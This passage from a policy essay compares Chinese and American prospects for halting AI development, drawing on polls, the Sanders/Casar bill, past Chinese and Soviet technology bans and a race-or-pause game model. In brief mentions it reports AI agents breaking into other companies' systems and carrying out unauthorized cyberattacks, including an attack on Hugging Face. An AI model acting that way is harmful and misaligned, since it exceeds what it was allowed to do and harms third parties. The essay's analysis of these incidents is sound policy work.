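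The premise that China's government does not answer to its population is only partly true. Citizens cannot remove their rulers, but the rulers watch them closely and make concessions to prevent unrest. These concessions serve the rulers' own interests, and they depend more on how likely people are to act together than on how many hold a given opinion.

### The end of zero-Covid

The biggest recent concession, if it was one, came in December 2022. For almost three years the party had tried to eliminate Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and Xi had put his own authority behind the policy. On November 24 a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had kept residents from escaping or firefighters from reaching them, though officials denied this. Protests spread to more than a dozen cities over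 the following days. Students held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and some protesters in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. On December 7 the government dropped most testing and let people with mild cases stay at home.

The policy was already failing before the protests, although the order of events suggests that they worked. The government had shortened quarantines and discouraged mass testing on November 11, two weeks before the fire. Omicron was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and reported infections reached a record of about 40,000 a day around the time of the protests. Local governments were paying for the tests while their income from land sales was falling by more than a fifth. In December, Mike Ryan of the World Health Organization said the virus had been spreading intensively before the restrictions ended, because they were no longer stopping it.

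Shanghai's lockdown in the spring of 2022 confined some 25 million people for about two months and caused intense anger, yet the zero-Covid policy survived. By November the virus was beyond control and people in many cities were protesting at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the policy's end. On December 1, Xi reportedly told the president of the European Council that the protesters were mostly students frustrated after three years of Covid, and that Omicron was less deadly, so he at least had the protests in mind. The protests probably ended the policy weeks or months before the virus and the cost of testing would have forced the government to abandon it.

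The government retreated without preparing for the consequences. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster shot. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the next two months, though China's official count was far lower. Many of these people would have caught the virus whatever the government did. But a leadership chiefly concerned with saving lives would have vaccinated the elderly first, and the government had nearly two years to do so.

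Zero-Covid was more like a halt to AI development than like the development itself, because the leadership imposed a burdensome restriction to prevent mass death. The public turned against it because it shut people in their homes. A ban on training larger AI models would not do that, so the party could probably keep one in place without facing mass protests. Crowds are also unlikely to demand a ban, because a danger that scientists describe in journals does not bring strangers into the street together as a fire or a mass layoff can. Public distrust of genetically modified rice came closer to a popular demand for technological restraint, but it concerned something people were going to eat.

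### What Chinese people say about a pause

There is very little evidence about what Chinese people think of a halt, and none of it covers the whole population. After Zeng Yi signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems beyond GPT-4, he and his colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing ran the first survey, an anonymous online questionnaire of 566 people about the proposal. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports that 27.4% supported the pause, another 5.7% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models, 30.6% were opposed, and 29.5% thought a pause would not work.

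A year later researchers asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, whether they would support pausing large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months. China Brief's *Survey* (2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reports that 35% would and 43% would not. American surveys have found much more support.

| Who answered | Proposal | For | Against |
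|---|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China, April 2023 | Six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4, or on all large models | 33% | 31% |
| 1,028 students in Beijing, April 2024 | Six-month worldwide pause on large-scale AI | 35% | 43% |
| US adults, YouGov, 2023 | Pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause of the kind the open letter proposed | 51% | 25% |
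| More than 1,300 likely US voters, Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI until rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

Some of the difference comes from the questions. The first Chinese survey let people answer that a pause would not work, and it is unclear how those who chose that answer would have voted if they had to take a side. Among those who took a side, 52% favored one of the two pauses. The survey's respondents were also unusual, since 92% had already heard of giant AI models and many worked in the field. Of the researchers who build such models, 46% opposed a pause, but 81% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in public services, as did 91% of the whole sample.

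The students in Beijing had similar priorities. About 85% thought the government should regulate AI, while 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Only 17% agreed that it could threaten human existence, and they ranked it last among possible causes of extinction, below nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and pandemics. These students have excellent prospects in a growing industry, so factory workers or older people might answer differently. But 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. A question about a verified agreement between the two countries might have drawn more support than one about a worldwide pause that didn't explain who would enforce it.

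Fear may also have distorted the answers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick have measured how much Chinese citizens hide in surveys about the party. They gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the respondents received a list with one extra statement, about supporting the party. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with the extra statement, without anyone having to admit disagreeing with it. More than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did with this method. An opinion on AI research is less dangerous than one on the party. But the students had given the researchers their WeChat account names to be paid, and a pause would have gone against official policy, so some may have hidden their support for it.

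Both Chinese surveys predate the 2026 accidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so they are a poor guide to current opinion. But they suggest that Chinese respondents who worry about AI tend to want the state to supervise it. The leadership also prefers state supervision, and it can satisfy these people without halting AI development.

### Voters and a veto

American opinion in the autumn of 2026 was far more hostile to AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In another poll, reported in The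 Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

Americans' support for a halt depends on how pollsters describe it. When a progressive polling firm asked about a specific bill, 68% supported a pause and a ban, including 63% of Republicans, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey from the same month, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it, and faster than China. These results are compatible if people take a "pause" to mean slowing down until somebody writes rules.

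The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September, goes much further than rules. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), it covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had already passed. Nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds that the government would have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The pause,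 however, would begin whether or not China had agreed to anything.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centers helped them and that well-funded groups campaigning for faster AI development got few victories for their money. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But almost nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in exit polls reported in Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026). Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that communities voting directly on data centers were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. About 33 of some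 45 local measures restricting data centers passed, but these were not votes to stop AI research.

President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. In September he called the alarm over AI a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times, and in November he rejected international controls on the technology at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have about 259 and 56, so they would need some 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate. Democrats are also not united, as Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work.

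American voters can influence Trump only indirectly, because the Constitution bars him from running again. His advisers and his party still face elections, and Congress could attach AI limits to a spending bill he needs, as it did with limits on nuclear testing in 1992. Sanders, a critic of Trump, told McQue (2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*) that Trump might be persuaded because "he changes his mind every day".

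Trump could take the first steps toward a halt without Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that his administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and that it has built a secret approval system for new models that works like licensing. It did this while an executive order ruled out mandatory licenses. These measures restrict the release of models but not their training, so they are not a halt, and companies could challenge a wider order in court. Yet an administration hostile to regulation adopted them months before the election, after new models had alarmed some of its officials.

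### Persuading voters and persuading rulers

In both the United States and China in late 2026, the quickest way to a halt was to convince the country's leader. If he refuses, American advocates can turn to Congress, the courts, state governments and the next presidential candidates, while Chinese advocates have no one else to turn to, and the police will stop them if they organize in public.

Moral arguments also influence leaders differently in the two systems. An elected politician who is as selfish as any autocrat can still halt AI because his voters want a halt for moral reasons. The elected leader in the earlier illustration tolerates a 3.4% risk of catastrophe because a halt would cut his chance of keeping office from 60% to 50%. If voters who favor a halt raised his chance under a halt to 58%, he would tolerate only a 0.7% risk. At 60%, he would halt even if he thought AI was completely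 safe. The insecure autocrat gains no votes by halting. If the risk of protests over AI lowered his chance of keeping office while continuing from 90% to 88%, the risk of catastrophe he tolerates would fall only from 9.9% to 8.1%.

Real democracies follow public opinion less closely than this example suggests. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. They reported in 2014 that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the views of the wealthy and of interest groups. Critics replied that middle-class and wealthy Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Several of the richest people in the AI industry say they want some limits on AI, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have called for a slower pace, but fewer want a ban.

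Opponents can obstruct a halt in either country, though at different stages. In the United States, they can defeat a bill in committee, in the Senate, through a presidential veto or in court, all before it takes effect. In China, their best chance would come after the decision, when companies and provincial leaders had to carry it out.

An American law, once passed, is also hard to undo, because repealing it requires the same process. A president's unilateral measures are easier to reverse, as Trump showed when he discarded his predecessor's AI policies. Xi could reverse a Chinese halt at any time. His government went from loosening zero-Covid to abandoning it in 26 days. A foreign government considering an agreed halt would have reason to prefer an American law to a president's promise, but China could offer only its leadership's word.

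A defender of elections could answer that they work, but with a delay. Voters became alarmed in September and elected a different Congress in November, and a president who shares their concern could take office in January 2029. A wait of just over two years is tolerable for most policies but may not be for AI. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that two years earlier people knew AI mainly as a tool for looking things up and making pictures, and that AI systems have since carried out cyberattacks nobody authorized. If AI changes as much in the next two years, the 2028 election could come too late. China's leaders could act within days, but this gives their system an advantage only if they are convinced of the danger.

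Americans who distrust Beijing reply that China gives up nothing by calling for AI safety until a limit actually constrains its developers. Neither Xi's warnings nor Andrew Yao's, some of which MIRI has collected, have stopped a Chinese company from training a model. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Washington. The accord that Trump signed with technology executives in September is voluntary. Even a vote in Congress for a ban can be weak evidence of intent, since a representative who expects a veto can please frightened voters without having to answer for a halt's effect on the stock market. Better evidence in either country would be the government forbidding a specific model that a developer wanted to train.

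### Which justifications travel

| Reason for a halt | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | A third of adults see a high risk | Includes the leaders, if they believe it |
| AI could take control from the government | Most adults want AI kept under human control | Threatens the party's rule directly |
| The rival would have to stop too | Meets the fear of losing to China | Meets the fear of American models |
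| AI will take people's jobs | Persuades many voters | Weak unless layoffs lead to unrest |
| AI companies can't be trusted | Popular, above all with Democrats | Supports party control of companies |
| The public has a right to decide | Part of Sanders's case for a ban | Challenges the party's own authority |
| People owe it to foreigners and future generations | Counts if enough voters care | Counts only if the leaders care |

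Survival, human control and restraint of the rival could serve both governments. Human control is probably the safest to rely on, because Xi has already endorsed the principle in public and it does not require anyone to accept a forecast of extinction, which most Americans and most of the Beijing students doubted. But both governments can accept the principle and still disagree about what it requires, since Xi can say that supervision keeps AI under control and Trump can say that a strong president does.

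The Center for American Progress argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to discuss slowing AI development, and it bases this argument entirely on preserving party rule. It says a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could bring the party down, and that the party probably expects such a system to come from a hurried American company. The argument is sound for Beijing, but an American politician could hardly campaign on making the Chinese Communist Party safer. Advocates would have to present the same danger to American voters as a threat to their own self-government.

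They could also give each country a different but truthful account of how a halt would restrain its rival. A halt that bound both sides would preserve the American lead, which Americans could welcome, and keep it from growing, which Chinese leaders could welcome. But each side would hear what the other was being told, and officials in Beijing might take American enthusiasm for keeping the lead as a reason to refuse.

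In September, Scott Bessent stated the objection that any American case for a halt has to overcome when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Job losses could produce a majority for a halt among people who never think about extinction, but they give Beijing no reason to follow. If Congress stopped AI development to protect American workers while Chinese companies kept training models, voters would also push to restart it, since most of them want to stay ahead of China.

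## Technologies that one-party governments have stopped, and why

The Chinese and Soviet communist parties have both stopped civilian technologies when no election or treaty forced them to. China froze approvals for nuclear power plants in 2011 and banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. It has also kept genetically modified rice off the market and criminalized implanting gene-edited human embryos. The Soviet Union abandoned a plan to reroute its northern rivers in 1986. The mining ban is closest in practical terms to a halt on AI, because officials had to find and shut buildings full of computers, and researchers abroad could measure the result.

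### How China shut down its Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no central bank. In a process called mining, computers around the world guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the owner of the first one to find it records the latest transactions and receives new bitcoins. Miners' computing power is measured by the hashrate, the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. Miners with more machines win more often but use more electricity, so they look for places where it is cheap. In China they found it in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan, where some local governments treated them as "data centers" and gave them tax breaks and low electricity prices.

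The central order came in May 2021, when a State Council committee on financial stability promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading and left the details to the provinces. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, was already closing mines. On June 18, officials in Sichuan ordered 26 mines to close within two days. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports, using University of Cambridge data, that the world's hashrate fell by 38% that month.

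The written rules followed in September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and ten other bodies issued a notice. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) lists the main measures: power companies could no longer supply mines, banks had to stop serving them, remaining mines would pay punitive electricity prices until they closed, and nobody could open a new one disguised as a data center. Local officials had their own reason to comply. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that their superiors would consider whether they had prevented new mines when assessing their record on energy.

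In November the planning agency began targeting mines inside state-owned organizations, according to Forkast, a digital-asset news site. Courts also refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose partner cheated him had no legal remedy. Officials who protected mines risked prison. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life for taking bribes and for abusing his power, partly to help a mining company.

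Many miners shipped their machines abroad. Between April and the end of August 2021, the United States' share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. By December, worldwide hashrate had almost fully recovered and mining had reappeared in China.

| Period | China's share of world hashrate | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
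| April 2021, just before the order | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | Almost zero | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Last quarter of 2025 | About 14% | Luxor, a mining services company |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, so the ban does not account for the whole decline. The figures for the summer of 2021 are also misleading. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, researchers infer miners' locations from the internet addresses miners use to connect to a few mining pools (groups that combine their computing power and share the rewards). These pools cover about a third of the computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server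 in Germany therefore appears to be in Germany.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that many miners probably never stopped, since it is unlikely that anyone could have secretly rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in a month. They hid behind foreign IP addresses at the height of the crackdown, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones again. They also split their machines among small sites and used off-grid electricity. The ban therefore removed perhaps half of China's mining, while much of the rest continued in secret.

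Cambridge's country estimates end in January 2022, and a later Cambridge industry survey has no figure for China, according to CoinGeek. Luxor's estimate comes from TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), a trade publication, which names Xinjiang as the most likely location. In December 2025 an industry executive named Kong claimed that inspections there had shut down at least 400,000 machines and cut the world's hashrate by about 100 EH/s, or 8%. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) attributes only about 20 EH/s of the drop to China, because North American pools lost far more at the same time.

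Kong's figures imply a worldwide hashrate of about 1,250 EH/s (billion billion guesses a second). If China had 14% of that, its illegal mines were running at about 175 EH/s. In the Cambridge data, the whole world's hashrate was only about 150 EH/s in January 2021, when mining in China was still legal. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so China's mines may be using no more power than before.

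In February 2026 eight Chinese government bodies issued a new notice with the State Council's approval, according to Conventus Law's *China*. Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation* reports that mining remains prohibited and that existing projects must end, so some projects evidently still existed nearly five years after the first order.

In the 2021 notice, the planners justified the ban by saying that cryptocurrency mining used a lot of energy, emitted carbon and added little to the economy. These reasons were real, since China had pledged that its emissions would peak before 2030. But they do not explain why officials closed the mines in Sichuan in June. In the rainy season of 2020, miners moved to Sichuan for its plentiful hydropower, raising its share of Chinese mining to 61%. Its mines would have been the last to close if carbon had been the only concern.

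Control over money explains more of China's Bitcoin ban. The first order came from a financial committee, and on the day the notice appeared, the central bank blamed virtual currencies on gov.cn for financial disorder, money laundering and danger to people's property. Bitcoin also helps Chinese savers evade the limits on moving money abroad, and the central bank was testing a digital currency of its own. Some miners and local power stations lost a good deal of money, but the leadership gave up nothing it wanted.

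### What would carry over to AI

Most of these tools would also work against AI companies. A large AI data center needs a lot of electricity and thousands of expensive chips, and the party controls the grid, the big banks and officials' careers. In one respect, training an advanced model would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Miners can scatter their machines because each works almost independently, but the chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, so developers usually keep them close together.

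But inspectors would have trouble telling what the chips were doing. A mining machine only mines, whereas an AI chip can train a new model or run an old one. Cutting off the power would stop both, so a government that wanted to keep existing systems running would have to know what each data center was computing. A company could also train a forbidden model inside a real data center, whereas Chinese miners only pretended to run one. The recovery of Chinese mining also shows how a limit can weaken over time. As chips improve, a hidden site of the same size can do more, so inspectors who monitored only electricity use would miss larger and larger training runs.

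Local officials would be much less willing to enforce a halt to AI than they were to close cryptocurrency mines. In 2021, Beijing's planners told them to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which Beijing wanted to promote. An official who closed a mine lost some electricity sales but pleased his superiors, whereas one who closed an AI data center would lose an investment that his superiors had encouraged. The data center's owner might also be a state company or his own government. Beijing would have to stop rewarding officials for AI growth before it could expect them to enforce a halt.

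Companies could also leave, as the miners did. Chinese developers already use data centers in Southeast Asia, and a halt that applied only to Chinese territory might push more of their work there. Beijing could ban Chinese firms and engineers from training models abroad and enforce the ban with travel limits like those reported for some DeepSeek staff. It did not need to go that far with miners, because it did not care whether they kept mining in Texas.

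### Reactors and rice

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI in another way, because the leadership wanted it. The accident at Japan's Fukushima plant began on March 11, 2011. Five days later, China's State Council suspended approvals for new reactors and ordered safety checks. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear power in China* also describes this freeze. Builders continued work on most reactors already under construction. The council lifted the freeze in October 2012, after about 19 months, but only for coastal sites.

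The freeze on inland nuclear plants has never ended. The government's energy plan for 2014 to 2020 called for new coastal plants but only feasibility studies for inland ones, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. *China is building half of the world’s new nuclear power* (Bernardi and Huang, 2024) found the moratorium still in force 13 years after the accident. *China's nuclear power installed capacity will reach 110 million kilowatts by 2030* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that the industry's association still mentions only coastal plants when it discusses construction in the five years to 2030.

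The stated reason for both freezes was safety, and there is little reason to doubt it. A serious accident would have killed people and destroyed trust in the party, and the run on iodized salt had already shown how frightened the public was. Inland plants would also draw cooling water from rivers that supply tens of millions of people. In Wangjiang County, Anhui province, retired officials and then the county government objected to a plant planned across the river at Pengze in Jiangxi. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had worked on China's nuclear weapons, also campaigned against inland reactors. It is hard to tell which objection mattered most, because the leadership shared the fear behind all of them.

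The freezes slowed China's nuclear expansion. Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026) reports that China missed its targets of 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2020 and 70 for 2025. At the end of 2025 it had about 62 gigawatts, little more than its target for 2020. The Taipei Times (2026) attributes the delays partly to Fukushima and partly to supply problems after the pandemic. But nuclear plants produce less than 5% of China's electricity, and coal, wind and solar power could make up the difference. China also kept building reactors faster than any other country, so no rival pulled ahead.

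The Fukushima accident led Beijing to restrain its own nuclear industry, which counts against the expectation that it would dismiss an American AI accident as American carelessness. However, Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, and the danger was easy to picture in a Chinese city. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, nobody died, and China responded with tests and calls for stricter supervision. The nuclear freeze was also a pause for inspection that the government could end when it was satisfied. It would be a good model for a temporary AI halt, but AI has no equivalent of the coast, where nuclear development could resume because officials considered the risk acceptable.

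Chinese officials never announced a ban on genetically modified rice. Scientists at Huazhong Agricultural University in Wuhan developed two varieties that resist insects and so need less pesticide. They began breeding the rice in 1995 and received safety certificates from the Ministry of Agriculture in August 2009, according to a University of Kent timeline (2017). More than a hundred intellectuals and prominent officials protested. Jia (2010), in *Chinese Green Light for GM Rice and Maize Prompts Outcry*, reported that supporters expected the rice to reach the market anyway.

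The safety certificates did not allow anyone to sell the rice seed, because a new variety also has to pass field trials that compare it with existing ones, and the ministry never let the rice into them. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese GMO Research Outpaces Approvals* (2014) describes this missing step and a nationalist and popular backlash against modified crops. Some farmers planted the rice illegally. In August 2014 an article hosted by the University of York treated the certificates as having lapsed, though the Kent timeline dates their renewal to the same month. Seed could not be sold in either case. In 2018 the rice cleared a safety review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and its developers hoped this would make Chinese regulators reconsider, according to Sixth Tone's *China's GMO Rice Gets Approval Abroad, But Not at Home*.

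Public unease probably decided the matter in this case, against the advice of many of the government's own crop scientists. Huang, an expert quoted in the York article, thought rising concern about safety had played a part. But the leadership could give way without risking a shortage, because China grows nearly all the rice it eats and ordinary varieties were yielding enough.

The government treated corn and soybeans differently. China imports both, mostly to feed animals, and foreign companies led in modified seed. Xi Jinping told a conference on rural policy in December 2013 that China should be cautious in spreading modified crops but bold in research, and should not leave the market to foreign companies. In late 2023 the ministry began licensing companies to produce modified corn and soybean seed, and a document published by APEDA, an Indian export agency, lists further corn licenses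 from 2025. The public distrusted modified crops in general, but the government became less cautious where its caution had made China depend on others.

### Gene-edited babies

On November 26, 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment the same day, as did researchers arriving in Hong Kong for an international meeting on gene editing. According to the encyclopedia article *He Jiankui*, the authorities suspended all his research three days later and called his work "extremely abominable".

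In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000 (Makowski, *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*). The court found that he had forged an ethics approval and misled the doctors who implanted the embryos, according to Sixth Tone. Prosecutors had to charge him with practicing medicine illegally because breaking the rules on gene editing was not itself a crime. In an article for The Hastings Center, an American ethics institute, Chinese bioethicists complained that this reduced a global scandal to a licensing offense.

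The legislature closed the gap with a criminal law that took effect on March 1, 2021. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* explains that the law forbids implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo. The ban is still in force, but it leaves laboratory research on embryos legal, and He Jiankui returned to research after his release in 2022.

China responded quickly to He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment mainly because he had embarrassed the country in front of the world's scientists. Officials may well have also thought the experiment was wrong, as scientists in China and abroad did. Their conduct can't be used to separate the two motives, because the state sacrificed nothing by punishing one man and banning one procedure. China kept a large and growing gene-editing industry, and no other government was trying to produce edited children.

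### The Soviet river diversion

For decades Soviet planners wanted to divert some of the water in Arctic-bound rivers to the dry south. In 1976 a party congress ordered research and preliminary plans for sending it to Central Asia, Kazakhstan and the Volga basin. Supporters hoped for larger harvests. Time's *Environment* estimated that the work would take 50 years, displace tens of thousands of people and flood millions of acres, with unknown effects on the climate.

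Planners and scientists argued for years at conferences about the Soviet plan to divert northern rivers, as a participant recounts in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Idea Is Intriguing, But …*. In the mid-1980s Russian writers joined the critics, campaigning in the official press with an emphasis on the villages and old churches the water would flood. In March 1986 Leonard Vid, the deputy head of the state planning agency, told reporters that the country could manage without the water for now, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow*. That August the Central Committee and the government formally ended the project. The decision held until the Soviet Union fell. Russian politicians revived the idea in the 2000s but didn't build anything.

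The writers and scientists influenced the decision, but Mikhail Gorbachev also had good reasons to cancel the diversion. It would have been enormously expensive, and the price of oil, the country's main export, had collapsed that winter. The party leaders of Central Asia lost water they needed for cotton, but they had little power to resist, since Moscow was then purging the Uzbek party over faked cotton harvests. Marcy's *Perestroika*, an American communist's attack on Gorbachev's reforms, describes the cancellation as a victory of the developed north over the poorer south. Marcy's politics shaped this view, but it is consistent with what Central Asian leaders stood to lose.

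### What moved the leaders

| Case | Ruling interests | Public unease | Expert advice | Standing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Decisive: control of money, energy targets | Minor | Minor | Minor: climate pledges |
| Nuclear plants | Strong: fear of an accident on the party's watch | Strong, especially inland | Strong: safety reviews | Minor |
| Modified rice | Some: avoiding anger at little cost | Probably decisive | Mostly favored the rice | Minor |
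| Gene-edited babies | Weak: order in research | Some | Strong: scientists condemned it | Probably decisive |
| River diversion | Strong: saving money | Strong among Russian writers | Strong but divided | Minor |

The ratings are judgments, since none of these governments published its deliberations. They show that leaders sometimes listened to people who could not remove them, as local officials do when they answer complaints. But none of the five decisions meets the test for acting against the rulers' own interests. In each, the leaders gave up something that mattered little to their power or was easy to replace. Rivals gained little that Beijing or Moscow cared about, even when American miners took over most of the business that China had driven out.

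Beijing regards AI as important and expects the United States to benefit if China stops developing it. In that respect, AI is more like genetically modified corn than genetically modified rice. The public distrusted both crops, but the government approved the corn once holding back seemed to leave China dependent on foreigners.

These cases are also no guide to how often one-party governments stop a technology, since each was included only because a halt took place. Many warnings failed. In 1992 about a third of the delegates to China's normally obedient legislature voted against the Three Gorges Dam or abstained, and the government still built it. China also built a river diversion of its own, the South-North Water Transfer, which carries water from the Yangtze basin to the dry north. Its central route forced more than 300,000 people to move. Scientists had warned of ecological damage, as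 they had in the Soviet Union. But the Chinese project supplies Beijing, while the Soviet canals would have watered distant republics whose leaders had lost favor in Moscow.

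## Rival states, promises and verification

China could freeze its inland reactors without worrying about what other countries did, because foreign reactors gave its rivals no advantage over it. A rival's conduct matters much more with AI, so China's leaders could sincerely fear the technology and still refuse to stop first. Suppose Chinese and American development each carried an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If both continued, the combined risk would be 19%. If China stopped alone, its leaders would still face the 10% risk from American AI, and American systems would keep improving while China's did not.

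### When a halt serves both sides

Many critics of a moratorium describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would rather both stop than both continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that this description fits only if states think losing control of superintelligence would not do too much harm.

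In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that builds it safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Both states lose C in a catastrophe. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused never does. But racing against a state that pauses improves the chance of winning.

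Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Let σ be the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and B = 0.15/σ the boost from racing. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^−B)(1 − P) − 1.

If the rival races, the state does best to pause only if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. The formulas give the following payoffs to one of the states for three values of C:

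| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, each state does best by copying the other, so a joint pause can last if each trusts the other to keep it. When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races. A government would therefore halt alone only if it thought a catastrophe was at least about nine times as bad as winning is good.

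A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it will pause even against a racing rival once C is about 1, but the laggard will not join it until C reaches about 3.7. This is because the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses. The result supports Daniel Remler's doubt that Beijing would negotiate a halt while it is behind, and counts against Kyle Chan's impression that falling behind has made China more willing to talk.

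The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be. In it, the two states that pause still eventually get superintelligence, without risk, whereas a permanent ban would give it to neither. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, but most of their evidence is Western. It includes open letters, American polls and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

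They also treat each state as a single actor, though they acknowledge that real leaders play "nested games" at home. Their example is an American party trying to keep the presidency. For an authoritarian state, the ruler's own payoffs can stand in for the state's. Suppose he values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe that kills him at 0. In the evenly matched contest, he would join a rival's pause only if losing the race safely left him with at least 61% of the value of winning. If losing the race meant losing office, the autocrats in the earlier illustration would keep only 10% of that value, so they would race. The elected leader would keep 70% and would pause.

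Xi's choice would therefore depend heavily on whether he thinks the party could survive American superintelligence. The party has survived being behind in AI for years, which might reassure him, but so far the American lead has been too small to threaten its rule.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

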